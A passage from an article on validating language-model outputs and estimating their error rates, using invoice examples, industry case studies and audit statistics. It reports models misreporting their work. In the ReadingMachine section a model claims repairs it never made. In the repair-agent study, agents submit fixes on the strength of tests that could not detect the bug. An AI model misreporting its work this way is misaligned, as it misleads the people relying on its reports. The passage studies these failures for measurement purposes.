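The first two rows differ because the validator did not recognise a stored value and so rejected eleven of the newer builder's pipelines and one of the older builder's. All twelve ran correctly in the engine, and they came from only three cases. The third row may instead favour the newer builder, because it uses that builder's own test. Chaves and colleagues conclude that any difference in acceptance depended on the instrument used to measure it.

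They also reran the October cases. On the set of 21, the older builder's pass rate rose from 78.6% to 96.8%, eliminating the newer builder's lead. Between the campaigns, Digibee had allowed the older builder more rounds of correction. The older builder's calls to the small model, which handles validation, rose from 10 to 29 per case, and its cost per case rose by a factor of 1.8. The extra corrections probably helped raise the pass rate, although the test environment also changed in the same weeks.

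The newer builder's cost advantage was much clearer. On the October cases, it cost 49% less per case in the first campaign and 74% less in the second, regardless of what the team counted as valid. Digibee made it the standard builder on 16 November.

Even a pass in the engine did not establish that a pipeline did what the customer wanted, because the tests followed one normal path with simulated services. The newer builder's own test was stricter and failed 26 of the November builds that the study counted as passes. Some of these had finished despite a failed connector or had sent out empty data.

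### A correct answer lost to a chart

A strict validator can also discard a good answer because a minor part of it is invalid. SealMetrics, a web analytics company, has an assistant that answers questions in text and sometimes adds a chart. In *Our AI Got It Wrong in Production*, Jiménez describes a case in which the model correctly answered a request for a comparison but gave the chart two data series when the schema allowed only one. The validator rejected the chart, which made the whole response fail, and the assistant returned an error page.

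The company found the fault in 1 of 162 benchmark queries to its live service. Its program now drops an invalid chart, logs a warning and still delivers the text. If the only problem is a list of series, the program keeps the first one. Keeping only the first series is riskier than Jiménez suggests, because a comparison chart with one series passes validation but no longer shows the comparison.

### Shift summaries with nothing in them

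Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes the opposite problem, a check that was too weak. A prototype turned logs of industrial work shifts into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. All the summaries were well-formed JSON, but none had content in every required section. Some sections lacked their fields and others contained empty lists, so the next crew might see no pending tasks listed even though the log recorded some.

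The prototype had no way to detect dropped content. The JSON parsed and the summaries read well, so the team found the problem only when it ran a schema check for missing sections, empty lists and null values. In JSON Schema, `required` and `minItems` could express much of this check. The logs were synthetic, so the 0% compliance rate is weak evidence of how often the prototype would have failed on real shifts.

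The team did not simply add a repair loop. It went through the output field by field and asked whether the value already existed in the log. For more than half of the fields it did, including times, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. The new version works in four steps:

1. A program copies these values from the log and puts the events in order.
2. The model makes only the decisions that need judgement, such as which section an entry belongs in, and labels each decision with the entry's number.
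3. A program builds the summary from the log and adds the model's decisions. If the model has also returned a copied field with a different value, the program keeps the value from the log and records the conflict.
4. The model links each conclusion to the log entries that support it.

The model can no longer introduce mistakes into the copied fields, which is a larger gain than any rise in the compliance rate. An ordinary invoice has fewer such fields, because its values are not yet in a form that a program can copy reliably.

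At first the new version met the schema for only seven of 15 synthetic logs (47%). In all eight failures, the operator had logged no system conditions. An empty section can be correct for a quiet shift, so the check was probably rejecting some accurate summaries. The team kept the check, but when there is nothing to report in a section, the program now adds an entry recording what it examined and that it found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%.

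These entries help a reader tell a quiet shift from a software fault, but they also make the schema check much easier to pass. If the model overlooks a task in a handover note, the program records that the review identified no follow-ups, and the summary passes. Like the clinical safety flags that had to be `true`, the entry then looks like evidence of a careful check. Compliance stayed at 100% when Microsoft switched to another model, but this is little evidence about either model, since the program now guarantees that every section has content.

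### Repairs that existed only in words

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) is an experimental program that reads a large collection of documents, extracts their claims and groups them into themes. Morrissey ran it on 152 documents about industrial policy, which yielded more than 17,000 claims. Some themes contained so many claims that the model's summary hit the length limit and stopped partway. The truncated output was not valid JSON, which gave the program a useful sign that the theme was too large.

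The program then asked the model to redraw the themes and split those that had failed, but the model kept returning the same themes. Giving it the full history of failed attempts did not help, so Morrissey also required it to explain what it had repaired. Sometimes the model described repairs while leaving the failing themes unchanged.

Morrissey next divided the work between two calls, one to plan the repair and one to carry it out. This was not enough, because the planner was reluctant to break up a theme whose claims belonged together. What worked was to separate two aims that conflicted:

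1. The first prompt asked the model only to break up each failing theme, by taking out the largest coherent group of ideas that could stand as a theme of its own without being too large. It did not mention elegance.
2. Once the smaller themes fitted within the limit, a second prompt asked the model to improve the grouping without making any theme too large again.

In the final run, the number of failing themes fell from four to zero over five rounds. Morrissey did not compare the methods formally, and this was a single large run, so the result does not show how often models report repairs they have not made. Morrissey's explanation is that the model preferred coherent themes even when they could not fit, but this is only one interpretation.

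Missing citations caused a similar problem. About a third of the sources had disappeared from the final text, and when the program prompted the model to restore them, only about a third of the missing ones came back. Morrissey then had the model write patches, each quoting a sentence and giving its replacement, which ordinary code applied. This worked better, although the code could not apply a patch that misquoted the sentence.

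An invoice pipeline can use the same method. If the model replies that it has restored the delivery line, a program can compare the new record with the rejected one to check whether a line was added or only the total changed. This requires the rejected record, which is another reason to store every attempt.

### Missing flights and an invented station

AwardWise runs a travel assistant that finds flights people can book with loyalty points. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, reports a fault in the version that customers used. When a user asked for flights over a week, the model passed a date range to a results filter. The filter had no date-range argument, and the surrounding software dropped the range without raising an error. The user received two flights for one day instead of six for the week.

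Both flights were real, so checking the rows would not have revealed the problem. The software had behaved like the tolerant receivers that Thomson and Schinazi criticise. A schema for the filter's arguments with `additionalProperties: false` would have caught the mistake. Hoang, who works at AwardWise, found the fault while testing the system and does not say how many customers it affected. The same tests revealed duplicate flights that had also been reaching users, but those came from the search results, not the model.

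An argument can also have the right type and refer to something that does not exist. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an example from the development of a factory analytics system at Siemens. Asked about defects at the bonding station, the model searched for a station called `BOND-1`. That was a valid string, but the station's identifier was `S4`. The search found no rows, and the model reported excellent quality at the station. In the simulated factory's data, the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

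In a follow-up experiment with 72 such calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers when any string was allowed and none when the system limited it to a list of identifiers from the factory's records. Such a list stops the model from inventing a station, but it could still choose the wrong one.

For a related reason, the model in AwardWise only chooses the filter settings, and a program sends the matching rows of flight data to the screen. Hoang compared this design with one in which the model retypes the whole table at every turn, using recorded search results and Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. The deployed design gave a fully correct table in 92.3% of 339 turns, against 45.7% when the model retyped the data.

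The model filtered and retyped a five-row table correctly 83% of the time, but a 100-row table only 6% of the time. Most failures contained real flights but the wrong set of them. In one case the model showed 55 of 74 flights, and in the next turn it filtered those 55 instead of the full list. Enforcing a schema is unlikely to solve this. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* found in an earlier test on the same travel system that 11% to 13% of table cells were corrupted, with little difference between Markdown, JSON and the model's own schema mode.

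With the retyping design, the model could also invent flights. In one run the search never started, so the model had no data. When asked for flights under 10,800 points, it returned two plausible ones in valid JSON and kept filtering and sorting them for five more turns. When the search failed in the deployed design, the user saw an empty table, so the failure was at least visible.

Some of the reference answers were wrong too. On questions about date ranges, AwardWise's deployed design at first scored 14 out of 27 and the retyping design 16. This was the only group of questions on which the deployed design lost, which prompted Hoang to look for mistakes in the test. One reference answer included 64 flights, but the correct answer was nine because the user had already asked for morning departures only. After Hoang corrected the references and removed two redundant questions, the deployed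 design scored 25 out of 25 and the retyping design 12.

Checking references mainly where one's own system does badly can bias a comparison, because mistakes that favour the system go uncorrected. Hoang reduced this risk by also checking by hand all 99 failures of the retyping design in the table-size experiments. In 96 of them the flights were real but the set was wrong, so faulty references to individual values did not cause these failures.

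## How to measure the error rate while the validator stays in place

A company can keep its validator running and still find out how often the model makes mistakes. It needs the correct answers for a random sample of the invoices, along with the model's untouched first outputs for the same invoices.

### The procedure

1. Draw invoices at random from everything that arrives, including those that end without a valid record.
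2. Store the model's first output before any coercion, clean-up or repair, along with the versions of the model, prompt, schema and validator.
3. Run the validator on that output and log the verdict, but keep the output in the sample whatever the verdict is.
4. Have a person write down the correct values from the invoice, without seeing the model's record or the verdict.
5. Compare both the first output and the delivered record with those values.
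6. Report first-attempt validity, the final pass rate, the repairs used, value accuracy and the delivered error rate together.

The third step matters because a verdict can filter the sample without anyone noticing. Verma tested rules that compare fields, such as one requiring a count to match the length of a list, only on outputs that had passed the earlier checks. None of those outputs broke the rules, but the result doesn't cover outputs that failed earlier. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients, usually the suspicious cases, get the definitive test. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* of the same bias when people mainly check the outputs a model was unsure about, because they then miss errors in its confident answers.

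The fourth step hides the verdict because reviewers tend to agree with a label they can see. Verma checked by hand the labels from a program he or she had written to sort failed outputs by type, and agreed with 140 of 144 when the labels were on the screen but only 69 of 100 when they were hidden. Seeing the label accounts for only part of this gap, because in 18 of the 31 disagreements Verma could not tell by eye that a text was too long. In *DataRecycle* (2026), which describes a system that builds datasets from web pages, three experts similarly agreed on the acceptable labels for the test records before they looked at any model's output.

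The reviewer should also start from the invoice, because it is easy to overlook what is missing when starting from the model's record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports an audit of a registry of links that record changes to documents. In a random sample of 34 links, 5 (15%) involved no change. The audit looked only at links in the registry, so it gives no estimate of how many are missing. An invoice audit that checked only the lines in the model's record would likewise miss a delivery line the model had dropped.

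### An audit of 10,000 passes

Suppose the company has processed 10,000 invoices and every one ended with an accepted record. It draws 300 at random, and a person checks them by hand and finds that 12 of the delivered records are wrong. The estimated delivered error rate is 12 / 300, or 4%. Because another sample could give a different figure, the company also calculates a 95% interval. The Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, gives 2.3% to 6.9%, or about 230 to 690 wrong records in the whole batch. If the 4% estimate is right, nearly 400 wrong records remain in the accounts after the 12 are corrected.

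The precision depends mainly on how many records the company checks and very little on the size of the batch. The interval would be almost the same for 100,000 invoices. The company would have to check about four times as many records to halve the width of the interval.

The 300 handwritten answers can also be used to score the first outputs:

| First output | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the validator | 268 | 8 |
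| Rejected by the validator | 3 | 21 |

The model got 29 of the 300 wrong at first. The validator caught 21 of these, a sensitivity of 72%, and rejected 3 of the 271 correct records. The repair loop then turned all 24 rejected outputs into accepted records, 4 of which are wrong. With the 8 errors that passed at once, that makes 12. The company can now put its log and its audit side by side:

| Measure | Based on | Result |
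|---|---|---|
| First-attempt validity | Log of all 10,000 | 92.1% |
| Final pass rate | Log of all 10,000 | 100% |
| Repairs used | Log of all 10,000 | 900 calls for 790 invoices |
| Model error rate | 300 checked by hand | 9.7% (6.8% to 13.5%) |
| Value accuracy of delivered records | About 3,000 checked values | 99.5% |
| Delivered error rate | 300 checked by hand | 4.0% (2.3% to 6.9%) |

The sensitivity is the least certain result, because it rests on only 29 errors. Its interval runs from 54% to 85%.

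*Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) describes an audit of data on superconductors that a language model had extracted from about 26,000 papers. After five kinds of check, 3,137 records remained. One check required each number to appear word for word in the paper. In a sample of 500 of the remaining records, 467 (93.4%, with an interval of 90.9% to 95.3%) had a value that was in the paper and belonged to the right material. One of the other 33 listed 6.5 kelvin as the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. That number was in the paper, but the sentence containing it reported that the films were not superconducting down to that temperature.

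The auditors were two language models that read each paper in full, and they disagreed on 20 of the 500 records. Both come from the same company, DeepSeek, so they may make the same mistakes. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the auditors.

### When the sample contains no errors

If none of the 300 records had been wrong, the estimate would be 0%, but the true rate could still be higher. If a share *p* of all records is wrong, the chance that 300 random records contain no error is (1 − p)^300. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

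```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%
```

If *n* randomly chosen records contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For the company, that limit would still allow about 100 wrong records in 10,000.

Small audits with perfect results are therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), people checked 49 random records that two automatic graders had both accepted, and all 49 were correct. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that the first author accepted 50 of 50 records about plants and animals. It gives a lower bound of 92.86% for the share of acceptable records and warns that the figure is unstable. All 50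 came from records with high model confidence, so the bound does not apply to the rest.

### Rare and costly errors

A simple random sample may contain few of the records that matter most. In Lu's database, 5.9% of records are marked as having a theoretically predicted temperature rather than a measured one. Among records at 250 kelvin or above, the share is 41%. Anyone searching for the best superconductor will see the highest-temperature records first, but a random sample of 500 would include very few of them.

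Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the records into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The overall error rate is then a weighted average:

```
overall error rate = sum over groups of
    (group's share of all records × error rate in the group's sample)
```

Repaired invoices are worth examining because they are more likely to be wrong, but a simple random sample of 300 would contain only about 24 of them. Suppose the company instead checks 150 repaired invoices and 150 that passed without repair, and finds 24 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the batch gives an overall rate of 0.079 × 24/150 + 0.921 × 4/150 = 3.7%. The unweighted rate, 28/300 or 9.3%, is far too high because repaired invoices make up half of the sample but only 7.9% of the batch.

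Equal samples from each group give a good estimate for the small group but a less precise one overall. Choi and colleagues simulated this with 8,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.5 had answered, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got an equal share of the checks and 2.46 points when each group's share was proportional to its size. The method works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence is used only to form the groups, and people determine the error rate in each.

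In the audit of the chemical dataset, people reviewed all 51 records on which the two graders disagreed, all 12 that both had flagged, and the 49 accepted ones. They agreed with one of the graders, a language model, on 96 of the 112 records (85.7%). That percentage applies only to this selection. Disagreements between the graders are much rarer in the full dataset, so an estimate for the dataset needs the weights. The published counts also imply that 8 of the 12 records flagged by both graders were correct.

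An audit can also correct a pipeline's totals. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used one to adjust automatic counts of legally regulated data in published prediction models. People checked 1,000 of 19,405 articles, and the researchers used the results to correct one of the pipeline's main counts, multiplying it by 0.415.

### Planting known errors

An audit may find too few errors to measure how well the validator catches each kind. The company can get around this by damaging correct records on purpose and counting how many the validator rejects. Here is a test of the Pydantic class for invoices, which includes the sum rule and rejects impossible dates:

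| Planted error | Planted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Currency missing | 50 | 50 |
| One digit of the total changed | 50 | 50 |
| Day and month swapped | 50 | 31 |
| Line dropped and total adjusted | 50 | 0 |

The validator rejected 131 of the 200 damaged records (66%), but this average depends on how many errors of each kind the company planted. To estimate the share of real errors the validator catches, the company has to weight the four rates by how often the model makes each kind of error. The test should also include undamaged records, such as an invoice with a discount, to measure false rejections. *DataRecycle* did this by mixing 200 damaged records into a set of 547.

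Planted errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. In the table, the validator rejected 31 swapped dates because swapping the day and month produced a month above 12. A model is unlikely to turn 15 March into the third day of month 15. If it misreads an ambiguous date such as 04/03, it still writes a valid date, so the validator would accept nearly all real errors of this kind.

*From Prompt to Variable* (2026) found a similar contrast with two language models that checked data extracted from financial disclosures. Both models gave the right verdict on all 60 short passages that the researchers had constructed. Of 60 real records that one model had already accepted twice, that model accepted 57 on a fresh reading, while the other model accepted only 42.

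Planted errors are most useful when they reveal a type of error that the reviewer misses. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of data from published studies and asked a language model to review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four unrelated pieces of text. It missed all 40 cells that the researchers had made wrong by swapping rows or columns, and it cited page numbers as evidence for the wrong values.

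### Passing checks in software repair

Software developers can test a check on a real fault instead of a planted one, because they still have the faulty code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, did this with language models that run tests while repairing reported bugs. Suppose a date routine handles foreign formats wrongly, and the model's test checks only that the output is text. That test would pass both before and after the repair.

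Xu and Wu reran each of 2,548 passing checks from 110 repair tasks on both the original buggy code and the developers' fix.

| On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | Passing checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 (39.5%) |
| Fails | Fails | 370 (14.5%) |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 (44.8%) |
| Passes | Fails | 30 (1.2%) |

The checks in the last two rows, which add up to 46.0%, would have passed even if the model had changed nothing, so they are no evidence that the bug is gone. Most of them do show that the repair did not break something else. The 370 checks in the second row do detect the bug, but they would also reject a correct repair.

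In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the model submitted a repair after seeing checks pass, although none of the comparable checks could have revealed the bug. The share fell to 21.4% with a general reminder to question its tests, and to 13.6% when the model was told whether each passing check also passed on the buggy code. The share of bugs fixed stayed at 66% to 67% in all three conditions. The study used two OpenAI models and tasks from two collections of Python projects, so the percentages may differ for other models and tasks.

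A company can apply the same test to its invoice validator by keeping every silent error that its audits find. When a developer adds a rule, the company reruns the validator on these stored records. If the validator still accepts all of them, the new rule catches none of the known silent errors.

### Language models as validators

A second language model can read both a record and the invoice and judge whether they agree, which a fixed rule cannot do. Such a judge is also a validator, with its own sensitivity and false-rejection rate. Several studies find that these judges accept too many incorrect outputs.

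In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write comments on 366 incorrect programs by school students, then had every model judge all the comments. People labelled the comments of six models as right or wrong. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the right comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. Of the wrong comments, 26% were missed by every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but also rejected about 16% of the right ones.

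You can't see this weakness from accuracy alone. Only about 7.5% of the comments were wrong, so a judge that accepted every comment would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Now suppose a judge catches 25% of wrong invoices and rejects 4% of correct ones, and that 20% of the model's outputs are wrong. The rejection rate is

```
0.25 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.05 + 0.032 = 8.2%
```

A manager who counts rejections as errors would estimate the error rate at 8.2% instead of 20%. Of the accepted records, 16% are wrong, and 39% of the rejected ones are correct.

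Jain and colleagues could not use 9.7% of the judges' verdicts because fields in the JSON were missing or did not match. This badly affected majority voting, whose estimates of the share of correct comments were at first off by up to 14.8 percentage points. After the researchers repaired some of the verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. A rule that rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges objected had a largest error of 2.8 points.

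### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people label a sample of outputs, the company can measure the judge's two error rates and use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct the error rate calculated from its verdicts. In the example, (0.082 − 0.04) / (0.25 − 0.04) gives the true error rate of 20%. As with any validator, the result depends heavily on the measured sensitivity. If that were 20% instead of 25%, the corrected error rate would be 26%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calculates confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the judged outputs.

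Jain and colleagues used a related method that fits all the models and judges at once. For each pair of model and judge, the share of comments accepted should equal the share that are right and accepted plus the share that are wrong and accepted. They estimated the error rates that best fit all 196 pairs, using human labels to constrain the estimates. Without labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for five of the six models, it estimated the remaining model's share of right comments to within 1.2 points on average.

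The labelled set was small relative to all the judgments, but people still had to label every comment from the six models, between 873 and 1,230 per model. The method also assumes that a judge is equally reliable whichever model it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail, and that corrections based on small labelled samples can be unstable.

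Having people check the records directly often takes fewer human labels than using a model as a judge. Choi and colleagues compared how many labels each approach needs for the same precision, with eight models judging one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct check. By the same formula, using the judge in the invoice example would require about eight times as many.

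The comparison even favours the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test them on. A weak judge can help choose which records a person should look at first, but it estimates the error rate poorly.

### Asking the same judge several times

Latent-class models are meant to work without human labels. They assume that each answer is either correct or wrong, though which is unknown, and that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge gives ten verdicts on each answer, and some answers get about nine acceptances while others get about three, the model estimates that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It also estimates how many answers are in each group.

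The standard version treats the ten verdicts on an answer as independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on answers that people had already labelled. A judge that was wrong about an answer tended to be wrong every time. The value of *n* repeated verdicts therefore depends on their correlation *ρ*:

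```
equivalent independent verdicts = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)
```

Qwen3-32B's repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.717, so ten of them were worth 1.34 independent ones. Twenty would be worth 1.37, and no number of repeats could raise this above 1.39. The same effect may explain why the judge of financial disclosures accepted 57 of its 60 earlier choices again, while another model accepted only 42 of them.

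The standard method treats a judge's consistency as accuracy. If a judge accepts a wrong answer ten times out of ten, the method will probably count the answer as correct. It underestimated the judge's errors in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation, which requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the easier question set, the 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted then contained the true value about 90% of the time. But the intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, so they were often uninformative.

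The accuracy of the estimated share of correct answers also depends on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. When the gap was below 0.2, the estimate was off by 34 percentage points on average. The judge in the invoice example accepts 96% of correct records and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of only 0.21.

A few human labels helped much more than further verdicts would. In three cases with a gap of about 0.16, labelling five to seven answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 28.6 points to 3.0. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose labelled answers with nearly the same share of correct ones as the whole set. The labels also did not help the method identify which individual answers were wrong.

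### What audits cost and when they expire

The audit mainly requires people's time. Jain and colleagues needed an estimated 200 hours to label the comments of five models, or about two and a half minutes per comment. At three minutes per invoice, auditing 300 invoices would take 15 hours. A company can shorten the audit by checking only the fields that affect payment, but it then learns nothing about the other fields.

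Some answers are not clearly right or wrong. One reviewer may accept a supplier's trading name where another expects the legal name, and even a written rule may not settle the matter. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, a person and a scoring program applied the same rule to 50 replies and agreed on only 35. The researchers sided with the program in all 15 disagreements and concluded that people find the rule hard to apply. The company can count unclear records separately. If 12 of the 300 are wrong and another 6 are unclear, the error rate in the sample is between 4% and 6%.

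Reviewers may also change their standards as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners using a tool that builds automatic checks from human grades. The participants refined their criteria as they graded more outputs, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift and argued that people cannot settle all their criteria before seeing outputs. A company can allow for this by having reviewers work out the rules on a practice batch, then apply the fixed rules to a fresh sample that supplies the published figure.

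Stored outputs create a privacy risk because invoices contain names, addresses and bank details. The company can restrict access and delete the text after a set period while keeping the verdicts and scores, but it can then no longer test new rules on those records. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text only for the audit sample.

An audit result also stops being valid when the model or the inputs change, and the company may not notice that the model has changed. For six of the nine models in Verma's experiment, the vendor returned only a general name that does not identify a fixed version, so the same request could reach a different model later.

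A regular small sample helps with gradual changes. If the company checks 25 invoices a week, it has 300 after twelve weeks. This is too slow for a sudden change. If the delivered error rate tripled from 4% to 12%, the weekly sample would contain about three errors instead of one, and that difference could easily be chance. The company should therefore check a full new sample immediately after any known change to the model, the prompt or the suppliers, and keep the results separate from the old ones.
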